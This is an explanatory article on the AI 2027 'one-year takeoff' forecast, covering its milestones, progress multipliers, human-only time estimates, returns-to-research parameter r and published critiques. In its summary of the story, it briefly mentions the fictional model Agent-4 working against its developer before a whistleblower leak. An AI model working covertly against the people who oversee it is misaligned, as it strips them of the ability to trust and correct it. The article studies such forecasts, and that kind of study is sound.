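# Could AI go from internal frontier models to superhuman performance in most fields within a year?

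## What is the one-year takeoff scenario?

In the one-year takeoff scenario, artificial intelligence goes from expert skill at programming to superhuman skill in nearly every field within about twelve months. The scenario begins inside a leading AI company, where models take over AI research. This speeds up the research, which produces better models that speed it up further. Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the period between AI that can automate most AI research and AI that is far better than people at almost everything. A takeoff counts as fast here if it lasts about a year or less. For most of the takeoff, the strongest systems are internal models, which the company has trained and may use itself but has not released to the public.

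The best-known version is *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month narrative with numerical forecasts, written by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, blogger Scott Alexander and three co-authors. One of the three, the forecaster Eli Lifland, said in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that on the large points, such as the timing and shape of the acceleration, the team wrote down roughly what it thought most likely. He said the small details were included to fill out the story, and most are individually improbable.

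In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later argued that such an explosion could be abrupt, perhaps taking weeks or less, because each improvement to a mind also improves its ability to find the next one. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He reasoned that AI that is mediocre at improving AI should arrive before AI that is superb at it, so the world should already be changing quickly when the superb AI arrives. *AI 2027* describes research speeding up step by step, as in Christiano's account, but over a period closer to Yudkowsky's.

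### The story, month by month

The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 has sped up the company's algorithmic progress by 50%. Agent-2 arrives in January 2027 and triples the pace of algorithmic progress. It is almost as good as the top human experts at building and running experiments, but much weaker at research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. Its research taste is on par with the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house, partly because of its hacking ability and partly to focus on research, but Chinese spies steal it in February.

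Agent-3, a superhuman coder, arrives in March. It is built on two breakthroughs that thousands of Agent-2 copies helped to find. One lets a model reason in its own internal vectors instead of written words, and the other is a better way to train a model on the results of its own long, compute-heavy reasoning. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times their normal speed. This speeds up algorithmic progress only fourfold, because research involves more than coding. By June the speedup is tenfold, though research would still slow by half without the remaining human researchers. In July OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version that is still better than every rival on the market.

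AI 2027 dates the superhuman AI researcher to August in a table, but its September chapter covers Agent-4, the model that fits this description, so the month is approximate. Each copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies think at about 50 times human speed. Algorithmic progress is also about 50 times faster than it would be without AI, limited by a shortage of chips for experiments. Signs then accumulate that Agent-4 is working against the company. A whistleblower leaks them in October, and a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to carry on. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending, and the dates people usually quote come from the race ending.

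In that ending, Agent-5, the superintelligent AI researcher, arrives in November, and the table puts superintelligence in December. In the narrative, officials consult Agent-5 in December as an adviser of extraordinary ability, but the plain statement that it far exceeds top human geniuses in every field appears only in the chapter for 2028, when the public also first gets to use it. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, explains such delays in public release by saying that a company in the middle of a takeoff would rather spend its resources on going faster than on launching products.

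### What each milestone requires

The exact definitions come from a supplement on the speed of takeoff, by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*.

| Milestone | What the AI must do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | The coding in AI research, 30 times as fast as the company's top coder, with 30 times as many agents as the company has human researchers, on 5% of its computing budget | March 2027 |
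| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The whole job of the best AI researcher, at the same multiples of speed and number | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | The same, with skill two further gaps above the best researcher | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Every cognitive task, with skill two gaps above the best human professional | December 2027 |

The thirtyfold speed refers to finished work, so a task that takes the top coder thirty hours takes the AI one, however fast it "thinks". The "gap" is the ratio between the company's best researcher and its median one. If the best researcher's labour is worth four times the median researcher's, the labour of an AI two gaps above the best is worth four times four, or sixteen times, the best researcher's. For superintelligence, the comparison is with each whole profession rather than one company's staff. This bar is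 so high that an AI could beat every living expert at everything without reaching it.

Later forecasts use two more milestones. The same group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from the automated coder (AC), a somewhat weaker standard than the superhuman coder. AI meets this standard when the company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The second milestone, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work but falls short of superintelligence.

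### Software, hardware and three kinds of speed-up

AI models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms and data, which get more out of the same computing power. Effective compute is the usual way to put both on one scale. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, defines the increase in effective compute between an older model and a newer, better one as how much more computing power a team would have needed to match the newer model with the older algorithms, given about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger scale. If the newer model used twice the computing power, and its algorithms also halved the computing power needed for a given performance, effective compute rose fourfold.

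The one-year scenario depends mostly on better software, because a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while a better chip takes a long time to reach mass production. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore ask what would happen if training compute did not grow at all. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating progress in which AI improves its own software on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

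People describe the acceleration with three different numbers, which are often confused. Labour uplift is how many times faster people would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves than it would with human researchers alone, so at a multiplier of 1.5, a week with AI produces as much progress as a week and a half without it. Overall acceleration is how many times faster model capabilities improve than they did in some earlier period, counting gains from both software and computing power.

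A worked example shows how far apart they can be. Contributors at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, asked what that implies. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and AI has done nothing for the other half, a standard economic formula gives a labour uplift of the square root of eight, about 2.8. But research also needs chips for experiments, and AI coders do not create more of those. Kwa borrows a rough rule in which research speed grows with labour to the power of 0.55, and 2.8 shrinks to a progress multiplier of about 1.8. Now add the assumption in *AI 2027* that software supplies half of normal progress, with hardware growing at its usual pace. Overall acceleration is then half of 1.8 plus half of 1, or 1.4:

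8× code → 2.8× labour uplift → 1.8× progress multiplier → 1.4× overall acceleration

The values are less certain than the relations between them. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the estimate, and AI may write more lines than a person would for the same function. *AI 2027* uses the same arithmetic to convert its tenfold multiplier for June 2027 into total progress about five times as fast as normal.

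Overall acceleration can also rise for reasons other than AI's help, such as a company buying chips faster. Anthropic's safety policy accounts for this in its threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold as having two requirements. Capabilities must be rising twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI doing the research rather than more computing power.

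The progress multiplier compares AI-assisted research with what humans would achieve from the same starting point, so even a huge multiplier can go with modest total progress if little is left to find. Suppose that human researchers halve the cost of training a given model every year. *AI 2027* explains that with a hundredfold multiplier, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but not for long. If humans would have hit hard limits after five to ten halvings, the AI would hit the same limits within weeks.

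### When the year starts, and which year it is

The year starts when the superhuman coder first exists inside the company, not when a product is released. In the story, the interval is nine months, from March to December 2027. The authors' central estimate was a little longer, with superintelligence in April 2028 if the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027. They thought events could plausibly run up to five times faster or slower than in the story. An estimate that starts at the automated coder, or ends at top-expert-dominating AI, covers a different interval.

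The date of takeoff is a separate question from its length. The story puts superintelligence in December 2027. The authors also considered 2027 the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that broadly matches people, but their medians, the dates by which they thought the chance reached one half, were somewhat later. When a forecast has a long tail of late possibilities, the most likely year can come well before the median. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder alone was 2030. Kokotajlo's overall median matched the story when the writing began but had moved later by publication, and Lifland told AXRP that moving the story by a year or two would have been a great deal of work. The launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and the authors have revised their dates several times since. If December 2027 passes without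 superintelligence, the story's date will have been wrong, but the claim that takeoff lasts about a year could still be right, because takeoff may not have started.

### The chain of assumptions

The one-year scenario requires six things: AI automates coding, AI then acquires research taste, the gains compound, there is enough computing power for experiments, skill at AI research spreads to other fields, and nobody slows the process down.

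The date when coding is automated mainly determines when takeoff begins. People have to automate coding without dramatic help from AI, as the essay *When Decades Become Days* points out, and software engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code. Even if automating coding takes until 2032, the takeoff that follows could be fast.

The length of the takeoff depends more on research taste than on coding skill. If AIs lack taste, a company with unlimited free programmers still has to wait for its human scientists to decide what is worth trying. Taste is also harder to train than coding, because a research decision may take months to prove right or wrong and there are fewer examples to learn from. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that most obstacles to a superhuman researcher would also have blocked a superhuman coder, so an AI that has reached the coding milestone has probably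 overcome them. But they give a 30% chance that closing the remaining gap requires new science and not just more engineering.

For progress to compound, each round of improvement has to speed up research enough to offset the added difficulty of the next. Otherwise, automation gives research a single large speedup that then fades.

The usual objection is that computing power would limit progress, because new algorithms need testing and a million AIs doing research with the same chips can run only so many tests. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* replies that better researchers get more out of each chip, and that the AI researchers the team surveyed mostly expected their work to go "somewhat faster" with many AI helpers and no extra compute. That is weak evidence for a tenfold multiplier, so the argument depends heavily on the assumption that these modest gains compound.

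The skill then has to spread to other fields. Lifland argues that large software projects teach general judgement, such as how to approach a big problem or when to abandon a bad line of attack, and that this carries over to other work. But a one-year takeoff leaves little time to learn from the world outside the laboratory. *When Decades Become Days* gives the example of Waymo's driverless taxis, which began honking at one another at night in a rented San Francisco car park. This fault came to light only once the cars were in use on a large scale. A model that has to become superhuman at business strategy without running a business might have many such faults that nobody has had time to find.

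Finally, companies and governments have to let the takeoff happen. In the story, a committee of ten decides this in a single vote. Even in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain pauses only long enough to move to a safer kind of model, and superintelligence still arrives. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write a longer delay but gave up because they could not make the geopolitics believable.

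## How does the original forecast reach superintelligence in about a year?

Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long the same progress would take without any help from AI. They imagine that OpenBrain's researchers have built a superhuman coder but are not allowed to use it for research, and that the company adds no staff or chips. They then estimate how many years these people would need to build a superhuman AI researcher and to reach each later milestone. The forecast divides those years by the progress multiplier, the speedup that AI provides. Lifland gave an example on AXRP of a step that would take people three years. If AI makes research five times as fast, the step takes three-fifths of a year.

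In the full calculation, the multiplier also rises during each step because the AI keeps improving. Each milestone has its own multiplier, and between milestones the value rises from one to the next as the research advances.

| Gap | Human-only time: median (80% interval) | Multiplier, start to end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10), plus a 15% chance of no gap at all | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years |
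| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |
| Total | 118 years | | 0.85 years |

The last column comes from a simplified version of the authors' simulation. Assume that the multiplier rises by the same percentage with every human-year of progress. If it rises from *a* to *b* over a gap of *H* human-years, the calendar time is

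*H* × (1 − *a*/*b*) ÷ (*a* × ln(*b*/*a*))

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the first gap, this is 4 × (1 − 5/25) ÷ (5 × ln 5), or 3.2 ÷ 8.05, which is about 0.40 years. The three gaps together take about ten months.

The forecast's simulation draws the human-only times at random from their ranges and gives median gaps of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years. The first gap is shorter than the formula's because the simulation includes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. The median for the whole takeoff is about thirteen months, longer than the sum of the three medians, because a gap can run decades over its median but only a few months under it.

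### Why the multiplier has to keep rising

Each gap is about five times as long as the previous one in human-only years. The gaps still get shorter in calendar time because the multiplier at the start of each gap rises fivefold from the first gap to the second and tenfold from the second to the third.

Suppose instead that the multiplier reaches 25 when the superhuman AI researcher arrives and then stays there. The second gap takes 19 ÷ 25 years, or about nine months, and the third takes 95 ÷ 25, or 3.8 years. The whole takeoff lasts about five years.

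| Change to the central case | Time to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 years |
| Multiplier stops rising at 250 | 1.1 years |
| Superhuman coder's multiplier is 2 instead of 5 | 1.2 years |
| Every multiplier is half as large | 1.7 years |
| Multiplier stops rising at 25 | 5.0 years |
| Multiplier stays at 5 throughout | 24 years |

The forecast's final multiplier of 2,000 matters very little, though it is the most startling number. Kokotajlo and Lifland similarly say they put little effort into estimating the multiplier's ceiling, because the story would be much the same if it were 1,000. The rise from 25 to 250 matters far more, but nobody has direct evidence about it because it happens after AI has overtaken the best human researchers.

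### Where the human-only times come from

For the first gap, the authors weigh four possibilities. They give a 15% chance that there is no gap, because people have been bad at predicting which skills will be hard for machines. They give 25% to the possibility that the AI only needs new training exercises, such as replicating a paper or predicting an experiment's result before it runs, with no more computing power. Human engineers might need two years for that. They give 30% to the possibility that the new exercises would need much more computing power, so algorithms would first have to become more efficient, and 30% to the possibility that new science is needed. Either would take people about five years. The authors expect years rather than decades because AI researchers have overcome similar barriers before. They cite game-playing AI, which progressed within about a decade from AlphaGo,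 which beat the best human Go players, to EfficientZero, which learns from far less data.

The authors derive the second gap more mechanically. They measure the total research behind an AI in years of work at the 2025 pace. They assume a total of 10 years by the time AI matches the company's median researcher, and guess that people would need another 5 to bring it level with the best, which raises the total by half, to 15. A superintelligent AI researcher is further ahead of the best researcher, by twice the skill gap between the best and the median. If equal gains in skill require equal percentage increases in total research, the total has to grow by half twice more, to 22.5 and then to about 34. The forecast's 19 years is the difference between 15 and 34.

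This method greatly magnifies any error in the five-year guess. The second gap would shrink from 19 years to 2.3 if people needed only one year to get AI from the median researcher to the best, and grow to nearly 400 if they needed 25. Almost all of the width of the interval in the table comes from this guess. The authors also work through a case where the answer is 10 years instead of 5, which makes the second gap 60 years and the third more than 500. Even with the first gap left at 4 years and every multiplier unchanged, the takeoff would then last about 2.3 years instead of ten months.

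The authors estimate the difficulty of the third gap relative to the second. They think it is slightly easier to surpass the best person in a whole profession by the margin the forecast requires than to do the equivalent within one elite company, where the median researcher is already very good. They then add half of the second gap's difficulty to account for extending skill from AI research to all other cognitive work. After rounding up, they estimate 1.5 times the second gap, with an interval from 0.3 to 7.5. Small differences in this estimate translate into vast numbers of years, which is how the upper end reaches a million years. The authors think that figure is probably too high, but say it is at least conceivable that software progress would slow dramatically if training compute never grew.

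Lifland told AXRP that the human-only years are probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. The authors could at least survey researchers about the effects of faster or better colleagues. Kokotajlo supplied some initial ideas for the human-only years, and Lifland extrapolated them to later milestones. The group acknowledged in *AI Futures Model* that it had only crudely estimated how quickly returns to research diminish, working backwards from its guess for the length of the first gap.

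*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay criticising the forecast, objects that many of these guesses build on one another. Errors accumulate when each guess is an input to the next, so the final answer deserves less confidence than any single step. They could partly cancel if the guesses were independent estimates of the same quantity. The essay still calls the model useful as a framework for updating expectations when better evidence arrives.

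### From instant coding to a fivefold speedup

The authors estimate that a superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster. Research as a whole would speed up much less, since coding is only part of it. To get from 100 to 5, the authors list the ways in which nearly free coding could help and guess a range for each:

- **Concentrating chips on the best project:** 1.5 to 3 times faster.
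- **Running smaller experiments where possible:** 1.2 to 2 times.
- **Wasting fewer experiments:** 1.2 to 2 times, from catching bugs beforehand and stopping failed runs early.
- **Running more elaborate experiments:** 1.1 to 1.5 times.
- **Shared blind spots:** 0.8 to 1 times, a possible slowdown because all the coders are copies of one model.

To explain the first item, suppose a team normally gets 20% of the company's chips. Giving the team all the chips today might make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because many of them would be mostly idle while people wrote the next piece of code. If coding took almost no time, the team could start a new experiment as soon as the last one finished, and having all the chips would make it about five times as fast.

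Multiplying the ranges gives a central estimate of 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. The authors settle on 5. They note that a superhuman coder would also help somewhat with choosing experiments, which would raise the figure. But the same approach gives an implausibly high answer for the next milestone.

### Three estimates of the next multiplier

That implausible answer is 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900. Kokotajlo and Lifland get it by starting from the superhuman coder's multiplier and adding a second round of savings on experiments, plus large gains from better research taste. They write that the result "feels too high", give it little weight, and rely on two other methods, which give 26 and 24.

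The second method starts from a company where every researcher works 30 times faster, and so has one-thirtieth of the usual computing power per hour of thought. In an informal poll of AI safety researchers, the median respondent expected to work at 60% of normal speed with a tenth of the compute. The forecast lowers this to 40%, because researchers at leading AI companies depend more on large experiments. It then extrapolates to a thirtieth of the compute and gets 22% of normal speed, so the company works 30 × 0.22, or about 7, times as fast as normal. The formula should give 26%, which would make the answer nearly 8, but this error is small compared with the other uncertainties. The reduction from 60% to 40% matters more, since the poll's original figure would have given about 14.

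They then multiply the 7 by three further factors. Having 30 times as many researchers contributes a factor of 3, because extra workers could watch experiments, plan them more carefully and pursue ideas that need little compute. Making every researcher as good as the best contributes a factor of 2.5. The third factor, for the lack of diversity among copies, reduces the total because it is between about 0.25 and 0.95. The result is 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

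The third method uses interviews from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024, the interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that each person at their company had been replaced by 30 digital copies, all thinking 30 times as fast, while computing power kept growing at its usual rate. The interviewees thought overall AI progress might become 2 to 20 times faster, and most identified the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint.

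Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise the answers as a typical speedup of 5. They double it to convert overall acceleration into a progress multiplier, since software supplies only about half of normal progress. They then multiply by 2.5 because the copies in the interviews are as good as the employees they replace, while superhuman AI researchers all match the best employee. This gives about 24.

The authors call the agreement between the second and third methods surprising, but the methods are not fully independent because both use a factor of 2.5 from the same survey. Without that factor, both would give about 10.

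The interviews also give a better reason than intuition to distrust the 417. When interviewees estimated the speedup from each cause separately, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments, their estimates typically multiplied to about 14, but when asked directly for the total, they said about 5. Multiplying separate gains seems to overstate the total, perhaps because the gains overlap. The superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 also comes from multiplying a list of separate gains, so it may be too high as well. But cutting it to 2 adds only about four months to the takeoff, as the second table shows.

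### From 25 to 2,000

The two largest multipliers come from extrapolating differences between human researchers to AI that is better than any human. The authors asked eight friends, all current or former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, compared with everyone being as good as the median researcher. The median answer was 6.25 times. The factor of 2.5 in the earlier estimates is the square root of 6.25, which assumes that today's mixed workforce is about halfway between the two extremes. For research taste alone, without engineering skill, the median answer was 3.25 times.

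The authors apply this factor of 3.25 twice, for the two gaps above the best human, which raises the multiplier roughly tenfold, from 25 to 250. For superintelligence, they extrapolate a little further and then reduce the result to allow for diminishing returns. This gives a final factor of 8, which brings the multiplier to 2,000.

The forecast assumes that research taste can go far beyond the best human level. The authors argue that the differences between human researchers show no sign of levelling off at the top, and that it would be a coincidence if the best person alive happened to be at the limit. They speculate that if there were a thousand or a million Earths, someone on them would have about ten times the research taste of today's best scientist, which roughly matches their superintelligent AI researcher. Minds designed differently from the human brain might go further still. This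 argument makes it plausible that research taste can exceed the best human level, but it cannot establish a tenfold gap.

*When Decades Become Days* describes how a speedup of 2,500, close to the forecast's last value, could come from choosing experiments that are 10 times as informative, learning 5 times as much from each, avoiding the bugs that spoil half of experiments, and using a twenty-fifth of the compute per experiment. Each of these would be a remarkable achievement, and the gains would have to multiply without reducing one another.

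*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* doubts that they would. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the parts of a job that cannot be sped up limit how much faster the whole job can go. If a tenth of the work stays at its old speed, the whole job can go at most ten times as fast. A 25-fold speedup therefore requires that at most 4% of the work stay at its old speed, and a 250-fold speedup at most 0.4%. The essay argues that AI research includes many activities besides designing and running experiments, such as collecting data and testing models for safety, and that some will be hard to automate.

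Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the rule applies to a fixed list of tasks, while better taste changes which tasks are worth doing. If an AI chooses experiments that are each twice as valuable, progress doubles even if no experiment runs faster. The essay's author answers that research is not a simple product of two factors, so progress on one activity cannot always make up for delay in another.

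In the comments below the essay, its author agreed that the objection rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. By definition, a superhuman AI researcher can do every research task without humans, so if some tasks are very hard to automate, the milestone itself will arrive later. That would be more a reason to lengthen the human-only time for the first gap, which was only four years, than to lower the multipliers. Time spent waiting for experiments is a separate issue, because it depends on chips as well as skill.

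In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland defend high multipliers by imagining a company with the same total compute as today's AI labs but far fewer researchers and much less time for them to work. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less algorithmic progress than today's labs should expect a company with many fast automated researchers to make much more. The comparison is useful against the view that labour hardly matters, but it doesn't show how large the gain would be, because losing researchers could hurt a company more than adding the same proportion would help it.

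### How much weight the numbers can bear

The forecast does not present the surveys as strong evidence, and it describes the two polls about compute as "informal, nonscientific" and only better than nothing. The larger poll, on Twitter, drew 185 responses, but it asked how much ten times more compute would help. The calculation needs the effect of having less compute, so this poll serves mainly as a reason to adjust the other one. The other poll has six data points, ranging from 20% of normal speed to no slowdown, and two came from one person who gave separate answers for theoretical and empirical work.

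Forethought describes its five interviewees as a small and biased sample, found through the interviewers' professional networks. It thinks they best represent researchers who expect relatively quick progress.

The survey of eight friends has the most influence. It helps set the 25 in both of the methods the authors trust, and it is the source of the tenfold rise to 250. The 25 is not very sensitive to the survey's result. Before seeing the answers, the authors had guessed 4 instead of 6.25, which would have given about 20 in both methods. The rise to 250 is harder to defend, because the respondents know the difference between good and excellent colleagues but have no experience of anything better than the best.

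In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. Kokotajlo chose some of the inputs and Lifland the others, and they didn't have time to estimate each one independently. The simulation also treats the multipliers as exact, so its 80% interval for superintelligence, from June 2027 to some time after 2100, reflects only uncertainty about the human-only times.

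Lifland told AXRP that the calculation helped determine the spacing of the milestones but was otherwise mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning. It is therefore not independent support for the story's pace either.

Assuming that training compute stays fixed makes the forecast more cautious in one respect. A real company would probably add chips during the year, which would speed up progress and matter most if software improvements began to run out. But the fixed amount is already enormous. The authors project that OpenBrain will have the computing power of about ten million Nvidia H100 AI chips in 2027. People disagree separately about whether even that would be enough for the experiments.

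Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch about the first two gaps. Four of them gave a combined median of 0.55 years for the first gap, and three gave a median of one year for the second, assuming it began in 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland had estimated 0.3 years for each. The forecasters did not estimate the last gap, but adding Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.16 years for it gives a takeoff of about 1.7 years.

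For the second gap, the forecasters expected people without AI to need only 11.5 years, well below the authors' 19. Yet their estimate for the AI was about three times as long as the authors'. Dividing the medians gives a crude average multiplier of about 12 for the forecasters and over 60 for the authors. FutureSearch's *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025) gives a reason for expecting a smaller speedup: real experiments can take weeks or months, and researchers need the results to decide what to try next.

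The forecasters were more confident than the authors that the second gap would not last long. The top of their range was 2.1 years, while the top of the authors' was 56 years. Their larger disagreement was about when takeoff would begin. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz gives FutureSearch's median for when the superhuman coder arrives as 2033, six years later than in the story.

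## When does AI-driven research speed itself up, and when does it run down?

The original forecast assumes that AI-driven research keeps getting faster. For that to happen, each improvement must speed up research enough to outweigh the added difficulty of finding the next one. Finding the next one gets harder because the easiest discoveries tend to come first. For example, researchers can remove duplicated text from a training set only once.

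### The condition for acceleration

Most attempts to compare the two effects start from a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how forecasters adapt it to AI. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much research AI can do on a fixed stock of chips, and let *R* be the amount of research labour. Jones's equation is then

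speed at which *A* improves = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here δ is a constant, and λ is 1 or less because people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. β is greater than zero and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the percentage growth rate of *A* falls as *A* rises.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R*, and dividing by *A* to turn the speed into a percentage growth rate, gives

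growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ − β)

Forecasters usually work with the ratio λ/β, which they call *r*. It is the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each improvement raises the growth rate when *r* is above 1, leaves it unchanged when *r* is exactly 1, and lowers it when *r* is below 1.

A simple calculation gives the same result. Suppose *r* is 2, so that doubling all the research ever done makes the software four times as capable. Doubling capability then takes √2, or about 1.41, times as much cumulative research, so each doubling needs 1.41 times as much new research as the one before. But the AI doing the research is now twice as productive, so the doubling takes 1.41 ÷ 2, or 0.71, times as long as the previous one. The *AI Futures Model* calls this ratio *b*, and the general formula is *b* = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

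| *r* | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling (*b*) | Time for ten doublings, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.19 | 0.59 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 3.3 |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 2.38 | 1.19 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1,023 |

The table doesn't account for duplicated effort, which would move every value of *b* closer to 1 but not past it. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as capable.

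Suppose the first doubling takes three months. At *b* = 0.7, the second takes about two months and the third about six weeks. The total never exceeds ten months, or 3.3 times the length of the first doubling, no matter how many more follow. At *b* = 1.2, the first five doublings take 22 months, or 7.4 times the length of the first, and the fifth alone takes six months.

The speed of a takeoff also depends on how long the first doubling takes, so it could be fast with an *r* below 1 or slow with an *r* above 1. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that AI software has recently doubled in efficiency about every nine months. *AI 2027* estimates that superhuman AI researchers would make progress 25 times faster. At that speed, the first doubling would take 11 days, and ten doublings would take about nine months even at an *r* of 0.8. If the first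 doubling instead took three months, ten would take 19 months even at an *r* of 1.2.

Taken literally, an *r* above 1 means that capability becomes infinite on a particular date, because an endless series of shrinking doublings fits into a finite time. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this will happen. Growth would hit some limit first, and the model only has to fit well until then. Ord also shows that growth can accelerate for ever without becoming infinite on any date. This happens roughly when the second doubling takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long, and so on. The distinction hardly matters for a forecast about a single year, because ten such doublings take 2.9 times as long as the first, compared with 3.2 times at *b* = 0.7. More practically, doubling times can't keep shrinking if each round of improvement has a minimum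 length, such as the time it takes to train a new model.

### Estimates of *r*

Nobody has yet observed AI doing all of its own research, so estimates of *r* come from the years when people did it. If software efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. In Tadepalli's data, efficiency doubled about every nine months, and the research staff of leading AI companies doubled in a little under ten months. That makes *r* about 1.07, so a small error in either figure could put *r* on the other side of the threshold.

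Other researchers have estimated *r* from different historical data. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) measured effort by the number of published papers and made separate estimates for several kinds of AI. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, estimated *r* in 2022. He and Tom Houlden estimated it again in 2025, mainly from progress in computer vision. Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated it from computer chess in 2024.

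| Estimate | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, worked example for *AI 2027* | 4 | |
| Davidson, 2022 | 2 | |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli, language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

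Kokotajlo and Lifland derived the highest value differently from most of the others. They guessed that the step from the company's median researcher to its best would take five years, which would raise total research by half, or about 0.58 of a doubling. They assumed that the same step makes AI research about five times as fast, which is 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.58 gives an *r* of about 4. If the step took ten years instead, *r* would be 2.3.

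Even in *AI 2027*, *r* doesn't stay at 4. Between the superhuman and the superintelligent AI researcher, total research grows from 15 years to 34 while the progress multiplier rises tenfold, which implies an *r* of about 2.8. In the last step, total research grows from 34 years to 129 while the multiplier rises eightfold, which implies an *r* of about 1.6. The group's later *AI Futures Model* puts these values at 2.77 and 1.56. These *r* values correspond to a *b* between 0.64 and 0.78, so about 0.7 is the fairest single figure for *b* in the original story.

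The estimates from historical data have serious problems. Ho and Whitfill point out that counting papers on language misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the "residual connections" in today's language models, which owe much to work on computer vision. Counting only the staff of AI companies misses academic research effort, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would lower the estimated growth rate of research effort and raise *r*. Another problem is that Jones designed the equation for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, while a takeoff might multiply research labour by thousands. The equation has no limit on how much work people can do in parallel, so with enough researchers it would allow unlimited progress in five minutes.

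Ho and Whitfill also calculate that if chips for experiments supply about two-thirds of the input to research, and their number stays fixed, the value that matters for acceleration is only a third of *r*. All their central estimates then fall below 1. Erdil and Matthew Barnett, both then at the research group Epoch AI, argued that *r* is probably near or below 1 once one allows for experiments and data. If *r* started above 1, they expected it to fall below 1 soon, before software became ten times as efficient. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that these constraints matter, but start from a higher *r* and expect it to stay well above 1.

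### Measuring down or measuring up

Kokotajlo and Lifland start higher mainly because they disagree with Davidson about what counts as progress. Davidson mostly measures how much less computing power 2025 algorithms need to match the performance of a 2015 model. Kokotajlo and Lifland would also measure how much more computing power 2015 algorithms would need to match a 2025 model. The second number could be far larger, since old algorithms might never reach some of the new abilities. They compare this to chess, where Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and still lose to the best computer programs.

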